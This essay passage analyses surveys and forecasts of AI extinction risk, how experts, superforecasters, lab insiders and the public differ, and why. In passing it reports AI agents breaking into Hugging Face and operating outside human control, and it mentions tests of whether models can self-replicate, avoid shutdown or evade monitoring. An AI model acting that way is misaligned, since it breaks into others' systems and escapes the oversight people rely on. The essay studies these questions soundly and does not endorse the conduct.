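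The direction of cause is also uncertain, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The handful of safety researchers may even produce most of the link, because they know the terms and are worried. On whether the risks are overstated, they differ from everyone else by about 1.4 standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. If they also know a term 1.5 standard deviations better than the others, which is only a guess, then seven such people in a sample of 85 would create a correlation of about −0.16 even if there were no link among the rest.

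A sceptic could use Field's data to make the opposite argument with equal justification, that fear of AI comes from not knowing enough machine learning. Respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, an advanced topic in conventional machine learning, were more likely to say that AGI is too far away to worry about (a correlation of 0.28).

Field also ran a small experiment, which is a better test of cause. Respondents each read one of four short passages and then rated the statements again. Three of the passages warned about technology: one by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose economic model of risk appeared earlier. The fourth, from the magazine Wired, did not mention AGI or existential risk and served as a comparison. Answers shifted slightly towards concern, but by too little to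 rule out chance, and the warnings shifted them no more than the Wired passage did. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. A few minutes' reading may also be too little to change the mind of someone who has worked in the field for years.

### Frontier labs and universities

Field's industry group could include anyone who builds machine-learning software for a company. *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) separates frontier labs from other companies. It is based on 40- to 60-minute interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits.

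Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, researchers said this was because it would amplify every other risk, and in 17 they feared that regulation and human understanding would fall behind. Only two researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

Those proportions do not apply to AI researchers in general. The interviewers found seven participants through papers on self-improving AI and similar subjects, eight through workshops on related topics, and ten through their own contacts and other participants' recommendations. They tried to include dissenters, but 157 of the 182 people they invited did not take part, and anyone who thought the subject was silly would have had little reason to spend an hour on an interview.

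Most of the lab researchers saw a fairly clear path from coding assistants to automated research through steady improvement of existing methods. Academics were more likely to expect major obstacles and to doubt explosive growth. One doctoral student argued that current language models could not produce ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because even experts cannot recognise such ideas in advance. Others pointed to shortages of computing power or data. But the groups overlapped. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and one researcher at a frontier lab expected the change to be gradual and visible.

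Participants had their own explanations for the divide. Everyone at a frontier lab said that colleagues discuss recursive self-improvement regularly, and some said that their managers encourage it. One former lab researcher had watched a series of objections turn out to be wrong as AI progressed. More sceptical participants pointed out that labs need to impress investors. Academics described a culture that rewards doubt. A professor said that "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough", and another academic said that a colleague who talks about an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crackpot. Several participants also mentioned that believers tend to leave universities for the labs, which would make opinion differ between the two groups even if neither workplace changed anybody's mind.

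This divide could widen if labs keep their best research systems for internal use, because academics would have to judge the pace of AI from products that lag behind what lab researchers use every day. Many of the 25 experts expected labs to do this, mainly to avoid helping competitors and to save scarce computing power. The paper's abstract puts the number at 17 of 25, but its results section puts it at half of the 20 who addressed the question.

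Field and colleagues found that experts agreed on the danger of automating AI research but were split on *red lines*, thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One former lab researcher said that a red line would hold back useful work if drawn too early and be worthless if drawn too late. Those who opposed red lines often preferred mandatory reporting of progress in automating AI research.

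The study counted only xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as frontier labs, so its lab group includes nobody from a Chinese lab. A professor from China said that people there mostly think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies care more about applications. Some participants described similar doubts in Germany and Britain. These few remarks cannot establish a national difference, but they are a reason not to assume that opinion in San Francisco represents the whole profession.

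### People who work on catastrophic risks

The highest estimates come from people who work on existential risk for a living. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on the subject polled the invited leaders and thinkers, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, about the same as the typical AI researcher's estimate in 2023.

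The question did not specify AI as the cause, and respondents understood disempowerment in different ways. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought a future without human control might still be good. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences kept a major influence, even if people as they are today no longer existed. The typical respondent's estimate for extinction from AI is therefore at most 25%, and perhaps much lower.

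Much of the difference in opinion between this group and others comes from selection, since worried people are the ones who choose this work. One critic also complained that the organisers had invited people who broadly agreed with one another and had sent them memos to read before polling them. The organisers accepted that the group was selected for its interest in the subject but replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the memos. The respondents may still be right, but their shared assumptions and reading mean that their 59 answers provide much less independent evidence than answers from unconnected people would.

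The respondents' priorities were harder to predict than their fears. When asked where the field should put more effort, 43 of the 59 chose the danger that *people* will use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. On average, they leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, although those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more. Some may have thought that misalignment already receives a larger share of the money.

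*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 security specialists in fields such as intelligence, cybersecurity and nuclear policy, 87% of whom work or have worked for the US government. The survey was conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026, just before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%.

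This estimate concerns a milder event than the safety leaders' 25%, though it sounds more alarming and has a much nearer deadline. Only one in four of the officials gave a probability of 10% or more to AI causing a global catastrophe by 2050, so the median must be below 10%. Many of them evidently expect to lose control of some AI systems without a global disaster. The agents that escaped in the summer had already operated outside human control, in a loose sense, by the time the results appeared in September.

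Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how much risk of catastrophe the respondents would accept. Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the actual risk at or above their own limit. Few surveys ask about acceptable risk, although it affects whether people want to slow AI down. Two officials who both see a 5% risk will disagree about slowing down if one would accept 10% and the other only 1%.

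The officials are not a random sample either. The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, supported the survey. The foreword presents the number of respondents as a protection against bias, but a larger sample does not remove bias.

### Superforecasters and specialists

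*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) describes a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered the same questions, which makes their forecasts easier to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran it from June to October 2022. Some of the experts specialized in AI and others in nuclear, biological or climate risks. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams within their own group, and finally in mixed teams. They could win prizes for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy.

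The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction (defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors) by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% for experts and 2.1% for superforecasters. The two groups' forecasts barely converged over four months of debate.

Individual answers in the tournament differed by far more than the eightfold gap between the medians. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of extinction estimates from AI experts and superforecasters ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

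The superforecasters gave low estimates for other dangers as well as for AI, so their low figure for AI does not by itself favour faster development. Their median for extinction by 2100 was 1% from all causes and 0.38% from AI. Subtracting one median from the other is only a rough guide, but it gives about 0.6% for everything except AI over 78 years, or 0.008% a year. In the earlier break-even model, ten years of delay would then lower the chance of survival by about 0.08 percentage points. The delay would be worthwhile if it cut AI risk from 0.38% to below 0.30%, even if safe AI would end every other danger. A person who thinks extinction by AI is very unlikely can therefore still have reason to wait, provided that safety research removes about a fifth of the risk.

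### What eight weeks of debate changed

In the spring of 2023 the institute tried a more intensive method and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read each other's arguments, debated and searched for the sources of their disagreement. They were forecasting whether, before 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

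The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap therefore shrank by about five percentage points, or a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group moved. Even this may overstate the effect, because the median in a group of 11 is the sixth-highest answer, and one or two people could have moved it. The worried group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. A large gap was to be expected, since the organisers chose people who disagreed, but it is informative that most of it remained.

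These sceptics had spent weeks on the arguments, with the arguments' best advocates available to answer questions. Unfamiliarity therefore cannot be the whole explanation for scepticism, though it may still matter for an engineer who has never come across instrumental convergence.

The two sides also agreed that powerful AI was likely. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. Their expectations for the next few years were also fairly similar, but they disagreed about what would follow. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do great harm, or that society might choose not to deploy it widely.

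The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that the answer to a leading crux would, on average, narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about one point.

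An example shows why resolving a crux can do little to narrow the disagreement. Suppose both sides think there is an even chance that evaluators will find such a system by 2030. A worried forecaster who puts the risk at 20% would go up to 30% if evaluators find one and down to 10% if they don't. A sceptic at 0.12% would go to 0.20% or 0.04%. The gap between them would widen to 29.8 points in the first case and narrow to about 10 in the second, which averages 19.9 points, the same as the original gap. New evidence can be expected to narrow the gap only if the two sides make different predictions about it, and their short-term predictions were mostly similar.

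The two groups agreed much more about the long term. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried group 40%, that AI would have severe effects within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a great fall in population or very low well-being. This is a much broader event than extinction, so the sceptics had not abandoned their view, but their answer suggests that many of them doubt the speed of the danger more than its existence. People with that view have a reason to expect enough time to respond, and less reason to rush.

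### When each group expects powerful AI

The dates experts give also depend on the group and the question. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The median safety leader polled in February answered 2033 for AI that could do more than 90% of all jobs better and more cheaply than people. Of the security officials, 63% expected systems resembling AGI by 2032.

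Different definitions explain part of the gap between these dates. The last few occupations may take far longer than the first 90%, and the institute's standard is the performance of top professionals. But the safety leaders' definition includes manual jobs, which should make their date later, so at least some of the gap of 14 years or more must be real disagreement.

Differences over when advanced AI will arrive explain only a little of the disagreement about risk. Among the safety leaders, those who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher probability of disaster, but the correlation was only −0.25. In the 2023 debate, the two sides gave very different probabilities of catastrophe by 2100, even though they agreed that powerful AI would almost certainly exist by then.

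Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) compared the company's staff with the American public. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. The two groups, surveyed in August, largely agreed about what AI could already do and differed mainly about how far it would advance in the next few years. The survey measured expectations about capability, not extinction risk, and an employee who expects such a discovery may be hopeful about AI, afraid of it, or both.

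### The public

Americans outside the field are gloomier about AI than the experts. In a survey that Pew Research Center published in April 2025, 56% of about 1,000 AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Most Americans also want a slower pace. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 64% thought AI was moving too fast, 27% thought the speed about right and 8% thought it too slow. This shows no clear change since February, before the year's main warnings, when 63% chose "too quickly" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 47%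 wanted American companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but more people feared humans using AI to do harm (52%) than AI agents acting on their own (33%). The issue may also be becoming partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45%.

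### The estimates side by side

The table includes only studies that asked for a probability.

| Group and date | Event | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction | by 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptics after debate, 2023 | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse | by 2100 | 0.12% |
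| Worried experts after debate, 2023 | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse | by 2100 | 20% |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | none given | 5% |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | before 2100 | 25% |
| Security officials, spring and summer 2026 | AI operates outside human control | 10 years | 33% |
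| Security officials, spring and summer 2026 | AI causes a global catastrophe | by 2050 | below 10% |

In the first two rows, AI experts gave a figure eight times as high as superforecasters did. This is the only comparison in the table between professions that answered the same question and were not chosen for their opinions about AI. The two debating groups also answered identical questions, but the organisers picked them for their disagreement. The safety leaders' 25% and the AI researchers' 5% cover similar outcomes, but they differ in date, period and cause as well as in who answered.

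The figures from 2022 and 2023 are also out of date. The tournament ended the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and nobody has asked the same two groups its exact questions since the events of summer 2026. Comparing the superforecasters' 0.38% with the safety leaders' 25% means comparing answers from before and after AI agents arrived.

The largest omission from the table is lab researchers, the group that raised the alarm. They have no row because no one was asked for a probability in the 25 interviews or in the petitions that lab employees signed. Evan Hubinger and a few others have published their own estimates, but those who do so may be more worried than their colleagues. An anonymous survey of everyone who trains models at the frontier labs, with separate questions on extinction and disempowerment, could test Samuel Marks's claim that senior staff worry more and show whether Hubinger's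 10% is typical.

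## Whether work inside a lab makes a judgement more reliable

Samuel Marks cited no survey when he wrote that senior employees at AI labs worry more than junior ones. Anthropic has published a survey of its staff, but its questions were about what AI will be able to do, not whether AI might kill everyone. Lab researchers gave the most dramatic warnings of 2026, but this does not show that they are, on average, more alarmed than other experts.

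In the UCL survey of mid-2024, O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI, though most of those firms were probably not frontier labs. The blogger Scott Alexander argues that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who never worked at one. His *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) cites AI Impacts' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment. Most of the respondents were academics, so the results show that alarm is common outside the labs but don't measure how common it is inside. These results were public by October 2026, so the 2023 answers are not AI Impacts' latest.

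If lab researchers are more alarmed, the likely reasons are that they see things others can't, were worried before they joined, gain from sounding worried, or picked up the worry from colleagues. Several of these could be true at once. Even a survey that confirmed Marks's claim wouldn't show which ones apply, because senior staff tend to see more unreleased work, to have joined earlier, to own more shares and to have spent longer among worried colleagues.

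### What insiders can see

Axios argued that it would be reckless to ignore people who work with models the public hasn't seen, but conceded that their warnings are too vague for anyone else to check. If access is the main cause of their alarm, outsiders who see the same models should become alarmed too, and so should everyone else once the labs release them.

Labs have more capable models internally than they release to the public, but the lead seems to be a matter of months. According to Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier*, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had a model that could reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and did not plan to release it for months. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton estimated Anthropic's lead in 2026 from a chart published by METR. From late February to late September, the best model available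 to most employees was on average about 5 points ahead of the best public one on an index of capabilities. That is a lead of four months if the index rises by 15 points a year, or two months if it rises by 30.

Lab researchers can also use far more computing power than customers can. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) compares a 36-hour research run inside a lab, which processes 31 million tokens (small pieces of text), with the roughly 3 million that a customer on a $200-a-month plan could process in the same time. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote that having GPT-6 Astra before its release raised his team's productivity enough to bring some plans forward by six months (quoted in *Living One Model Ahead*, Liberty, 2026). Someone who has watched hundreds of agents work through the night may reasonably expect faster progress than someone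 who has only used a chatbot.

Insiders also learn of failures first, though the public sometimes hears about them fairly soon. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and METR's president discussed the incident before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

Seeing new models a few months before outsiders do can explain some of the disagreement about extinction, but not the largest gaps. Setting aside differences in wording and date, someone who starts at 5%, the typical answer in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, would need evidence about twice as likely to appear if AI is going to kill everyone as if it isn't to reach Evan Hubinger's 10%. The evidence would have to be 29 times as likely for someone starting from the median superforecaster's 0.38%, and more than a million times as likely for someone starting from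 Andrew Ng's one in ten million. Unreleased models might plausibly provide evidence strong enough to double the odds. Evidence strong enough to multiply them by a million would have to be extraordinary, and outsiders would normally see it too within months.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's work are the best test of what happens when outsiders get access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from October, relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. In November METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on a much deeper inspection for which Anthropic had shared extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that Anthropic's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed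 Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same day. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, but METR could still publish its main conclusions. It reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. Seeing the evidence therefore left METR roughly as uncertain as Anthropic's own researchers. METR did not arrive at a probability of extinction, and nothing it published suggests that the redacted evidence would settle that question for a sceptic.

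METR's staff are also unusual outsiders, because people who choose to evaluate dangerous AI for a living tend to be worried about it already. A better test would recruit both worried and sceptical experts, give a random half of each group a month with a lab's best internal model, and ask everyone for estimates before and after. Such access is feasible, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

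In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes forbidding labs from using a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. This would produce some of the same evidence, because opinion outside the labs should move closer to opinion inside if access to unreleased models explains insiders' alarm. But the rule would be hard for labs to comply with if insiders are right about the danger. Parekh recounts an Axios report of 24 November, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their most capable internal models are safe to release.

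### Who joins and who speaks

Some lab researchers were worried long before they had access to any secret models. Alexander points out that in October 2013 Dario Amodei joined Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in a long discussion about how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. A company founded by people with such fears will attract others who share them.

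The UCL survey suggests that believing AGI is inevitable can lead people to fear AI, to build it, or to do both. About 5% of the researchers who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Those who thought it inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

A second kind of selection affects whom the public hears. Researchers who resign in protest get news coverage that those who stay because they see no problem rarely get. Imagine a lab with 2,000 researchers, 200 of them deeply worried. If one in 20 of the worried researchers speaks out, and one in 900 of the others, the public hears from ten worried researchers and two others, although the others outnumber the worried by nine to one. The real proportions are unknown, and they can't be inferred from the 1,324 signatures on "Pacing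 the Frontier" because the statement did not mention extinction.

Selection doesn't explain well why some people changed their minds. Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades before he left Google in 2023 to warn about them. Paul Christiano had worried about AI for years, but his estimates for the near future seem to have risen during the autumn of 2026. A belief that is common in the labs because of selection can also still be true. People who expected powerful AI early had good reason to join the labs, and they have been right about a good deal of what followed.

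A lab could test whether working there changes its employees' views by asking new hires for a confidential estimate in their first week and again every year, including the year they leave. If estimates start higher than those of other AI researchers and stay level, the difference comes mostly from who joins the lab. If they start at the same level as other researchers' estimates and then rise, something at the lab is changing people's minds.

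### The charge that warnings are marketing

Many critics think warnings of extinction are advertising. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, observes that such a warning also advertises how powerful the technology is. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who talk this way are calling their own work supremely important and asking for unprecedented investment. The technology critic Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, says that stories of rogue AI impress investors. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, wants people to challenge a story that he says the industry has imposed. According to Alexander, the most popular version of this criticism is that large companies want rules so strict that only they could comply.

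If the critics are right, the warnings should come mainly from people who profit from them, grow louder when companies need money, and stop when they hurt those people's interests. The timing does fit, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, but the other two predictions fit the evidence badly.

Alexander's strongest reply is that many people with nothing to sell say the same things. Yoshua Bengio began warning about AI as an academic, and Hinton gave up a job at Google to do so, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Alexander also quotes Amodei in 2017, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, hoping that AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety as their number grew. The 2017 remark is good evidence that Amodei's fear is sincere, but weaker evidence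 about why his company publicises the fear when it does, because the company can also benefit from publicising a sincere belief.

Both motives appear in an episode from 2017, which Alexander quotes from a New Yorker article. Page Hedley, a lawyer whom Amodei had brought in to advise OpenAI on ethics and policy, proposed to executives that AI labs form a coalition to avoid a catastrophic arms race. As Hedley remembers it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept coming back to how they could raise more money. By his account, people at OpenAI were worried about a race well before that worry could help sell anything, and colleagues with commercial aims saw it as a distraction.

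Some people have also risked or given up money to give their warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo risked OpenAI shares that Alexander values at $2 million, and Jacob Coxon gave up unvested shares in Anthropic. Someone who only wanted to raise the share price would have kept the shares. These sacrifices are strong evidence that the people who made them are sincere, but no evidence that they are right, since people have given up far more for beliefs that turned out to be wrong.

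People also have financial reasons to be reassuring. Lab employees who stay earn salaries and shares that depend on continued development, and a real slowdown could cost them a lot of money. The UCL finding that researchers in firms think the public worries too much fits the idea that income shapes opinion. Marc Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, Jensen Huang sells the chips, and LeCun is raising money for a rival design. One can find a financial motive for nearly every position in the debate, so such motives are a poor guide to who is right.

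Even if lab employees' motives all pointed one way, they would not show whether the employees' judgements were correct. Insurers profit when people fear fires, but fires are still a real danger. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker's word, such as the UK AI Security Institute's tests of whether models can evade monitoring.

If the warnings are marketing, executives should sound calmer in internal messages than in public. Coxon says they sound more worried in private. Axios reported that the dozens of insiders it had talked to over several months sounded increasingly frightened. But Coxon is one witness, and a conversation with a journalist is not very private. The best test would be private records, such as documents disclosed in a lawsuit or an official investigation.

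### Colleagues who share a view

People who work together may also adopt one another's fears and estimates. Hinton has said that he lowered his estimate to account for other people's opinions. That is a sensible way to use what others know, but if everyone does it, a figure such as 10% can keep circulating after people have forgotten what it was based on.

The most interesting evidence is Coxon's comparison of OpenAI, which he joined in July 2023, and Anthropic, where he moved in July 2026 (TechSpot, 2026). He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", but that people at Anthropic understand them well. Both companies have some of the most capable models in the world, so if access alone produced alarm, their staff should be about equally alarmed. The difference he describes fits selection or shared culture better. However, this is one person's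 impression, and he had spent only about two months at Anthropic.

Shared opinions reduce how much can be learned from asking many people. If each pair of people in a group of *n* makes errors with a correlation of *r*, the group's average is only as informative as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty colleagues are equivalent to about 1.9 independent experts, and thirteen hundred are equivalent to 2.0. After the first few people, hearing from more adds almost nothing unless they have different evidence or reasons.

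The same reasoning applies to sceptics. Academics told Field and colleagues that their peers might treat anyone who talks about an intelligence explosion as a crackpot, so agreement in a university department can be as uninformative as agreement in a lab. But colleagues may also share a view because it is correct, as when they pass on a well-tested result.

One way to measure the effect is to track employees who change labs. If people who move from OpenAI to Anthropic raise their estimates within weeks, before they have learned much that is new, culture is the likely cause. Asking each person for their reasoning would also help, because an estimate of 10% from two hundred people is much more persuasive if they reached it through different arguments than if they all relied on the same one.

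### The certainty trough

Sociologists have studied how closeness to a technology affects confidence in it. Donald MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, calls it an oversimplification to say that insiders trust a technology most and ignorant outsiders fear it. He had studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how many assumptions went into them, and were fairly uncertain. People one step away, such as officials who relied on the missiles but did not test them, were the most confident. Uncertainty was higher again among people who were far from the programme or opposed to it. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the dip in the middle is the *certainty trough*.

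If AI follows this pattern, the researchers who train and test frontier models should be unsure whether those models are safe. Investors, product managers and firms that build on the models should be more certain, and critics and the public should be distrustful. Quite a lot of the evidence fits. Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure what the internal evidence meant, and the investor Andreessen compares AI to a toaster.

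O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey supports the idea too, writing that "distance lends enchantment" and that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain. But the survey doesn't show this clearly. It compared sectors, which is a rough measure of closeness, and researchers in firms were more relaxed about risk than academics. That fits the theory if the firm researchers mostly build products with other people's models, which would put them one step away, in the trough, but contradicts it if they train the models themselves. The survey also predates models that reason at length, as Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* pointed out.

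Lab researchers are confident about some things. Jakub Pachocki, for example, has a "strong expectation" that rapid progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. The trough may describe lab researchers' doubts about whether AI is safe, but it does not describe their confidence about its speed.

Uncertainty about safety can by itself produce an alarming estimate. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20% should report about 10%. A confident person one step removed from the work might report 0.1%. The first person's estimate is about a hundred times as high only because that person is unsure. MacKenzie's pattern is a reason to be wary of reassurance from people who use a technology without having tested it, though it doesn't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

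### Who has been right about the pace of AI

Past forecasts offer a more direct test of judgement. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts by company leaders, AI researchers, superforecasters and himself with about 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

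| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| AI's score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | passed in April 2026 |
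| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within the range he had given, and the other two were much too slow. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. He blames himself for assuming that the faster progress since 2024 might not last. But he and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the size of the economy.

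*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and others, was one of the most accurate forecasts he considered. Events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed it described. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI about a year before it appeared, so he didn't need current access to unreleased models to do well, though what he had learned there may have helped.

Todd's scoring is informal. The groups did not all answer the same questions, he chose which statements by company leaders to count, and allowing a six-month forecast up to 18 months is generous. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which holds prominent people to their deadlines, found that only one of five settled predictions had come true. That prediction was that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal. The misses included Hinton's forecast that radiologists would soon be obsolete and Amodei's that AI would write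 90% of code by 2025. Amodei's looks much better by Todd's standard, since AI now writes most of the code at the major AI companies. But five famous predictions are too few to rank anybody.

Forecasters have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for several other tests were fairly close, but the median for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 62%, and the best model scored 82%. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concludes that AI researchers surveyed in 2016 were about right in their forecasts for the next six years. The large underestimates are mostly from the last two years.

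Company leaders also have an advantage in near-term forecasting because they know what their labs are training and when they plan to release it. Their forecasts for the next six months are partly reports of their own plans. This knowledge helps much less with predicting what a superintelligence would do.

### What the 2022 tournament showed

The Forecasting Research Institute's scoring is more systematic because experts and superforecasters in its 2022 tournament answered the same questions. When the institute reported its results, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

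| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI progress surprised both experts and superforecasters, but it surprised superforecasters more. The experts may have come closer because they expect more of technology in general, not because they understand it better. They also expected faster progress in climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress are therefore not necessarily a reason to trust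 their higher estimates of extinction.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple rule that continued the current trend. The institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks. However, with only 38 questions, on subjects as different as bioweapons and carbon capture, the institute could have missed a modest link.

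### Why being right about pace is not enough

A forecast of extinction combines several judgements, and a good record on the pace of AI supports only one of them. Suppose a person gives a 30% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2036 and a 5% chance that it kills everyone if it does. Their estimate of the chance of extinction from it is then 1.5%. If Todd's results persuade them to raise the first figure to 90%, the estimate triples to 4.5%. They would have to raise the second figure to get near Hubinger's 10%, and mathematics test scores don't show what that figure should be.

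If AI improves faster than expected, that might still be a reasonable basis for raising the 5% estimate, because researchers would have less time to learn how to align it. But how much to raise it depends on how quickly alignment research is progressing and how well institutions respond, and neither Todd nor the tournament scored forecasts of those.

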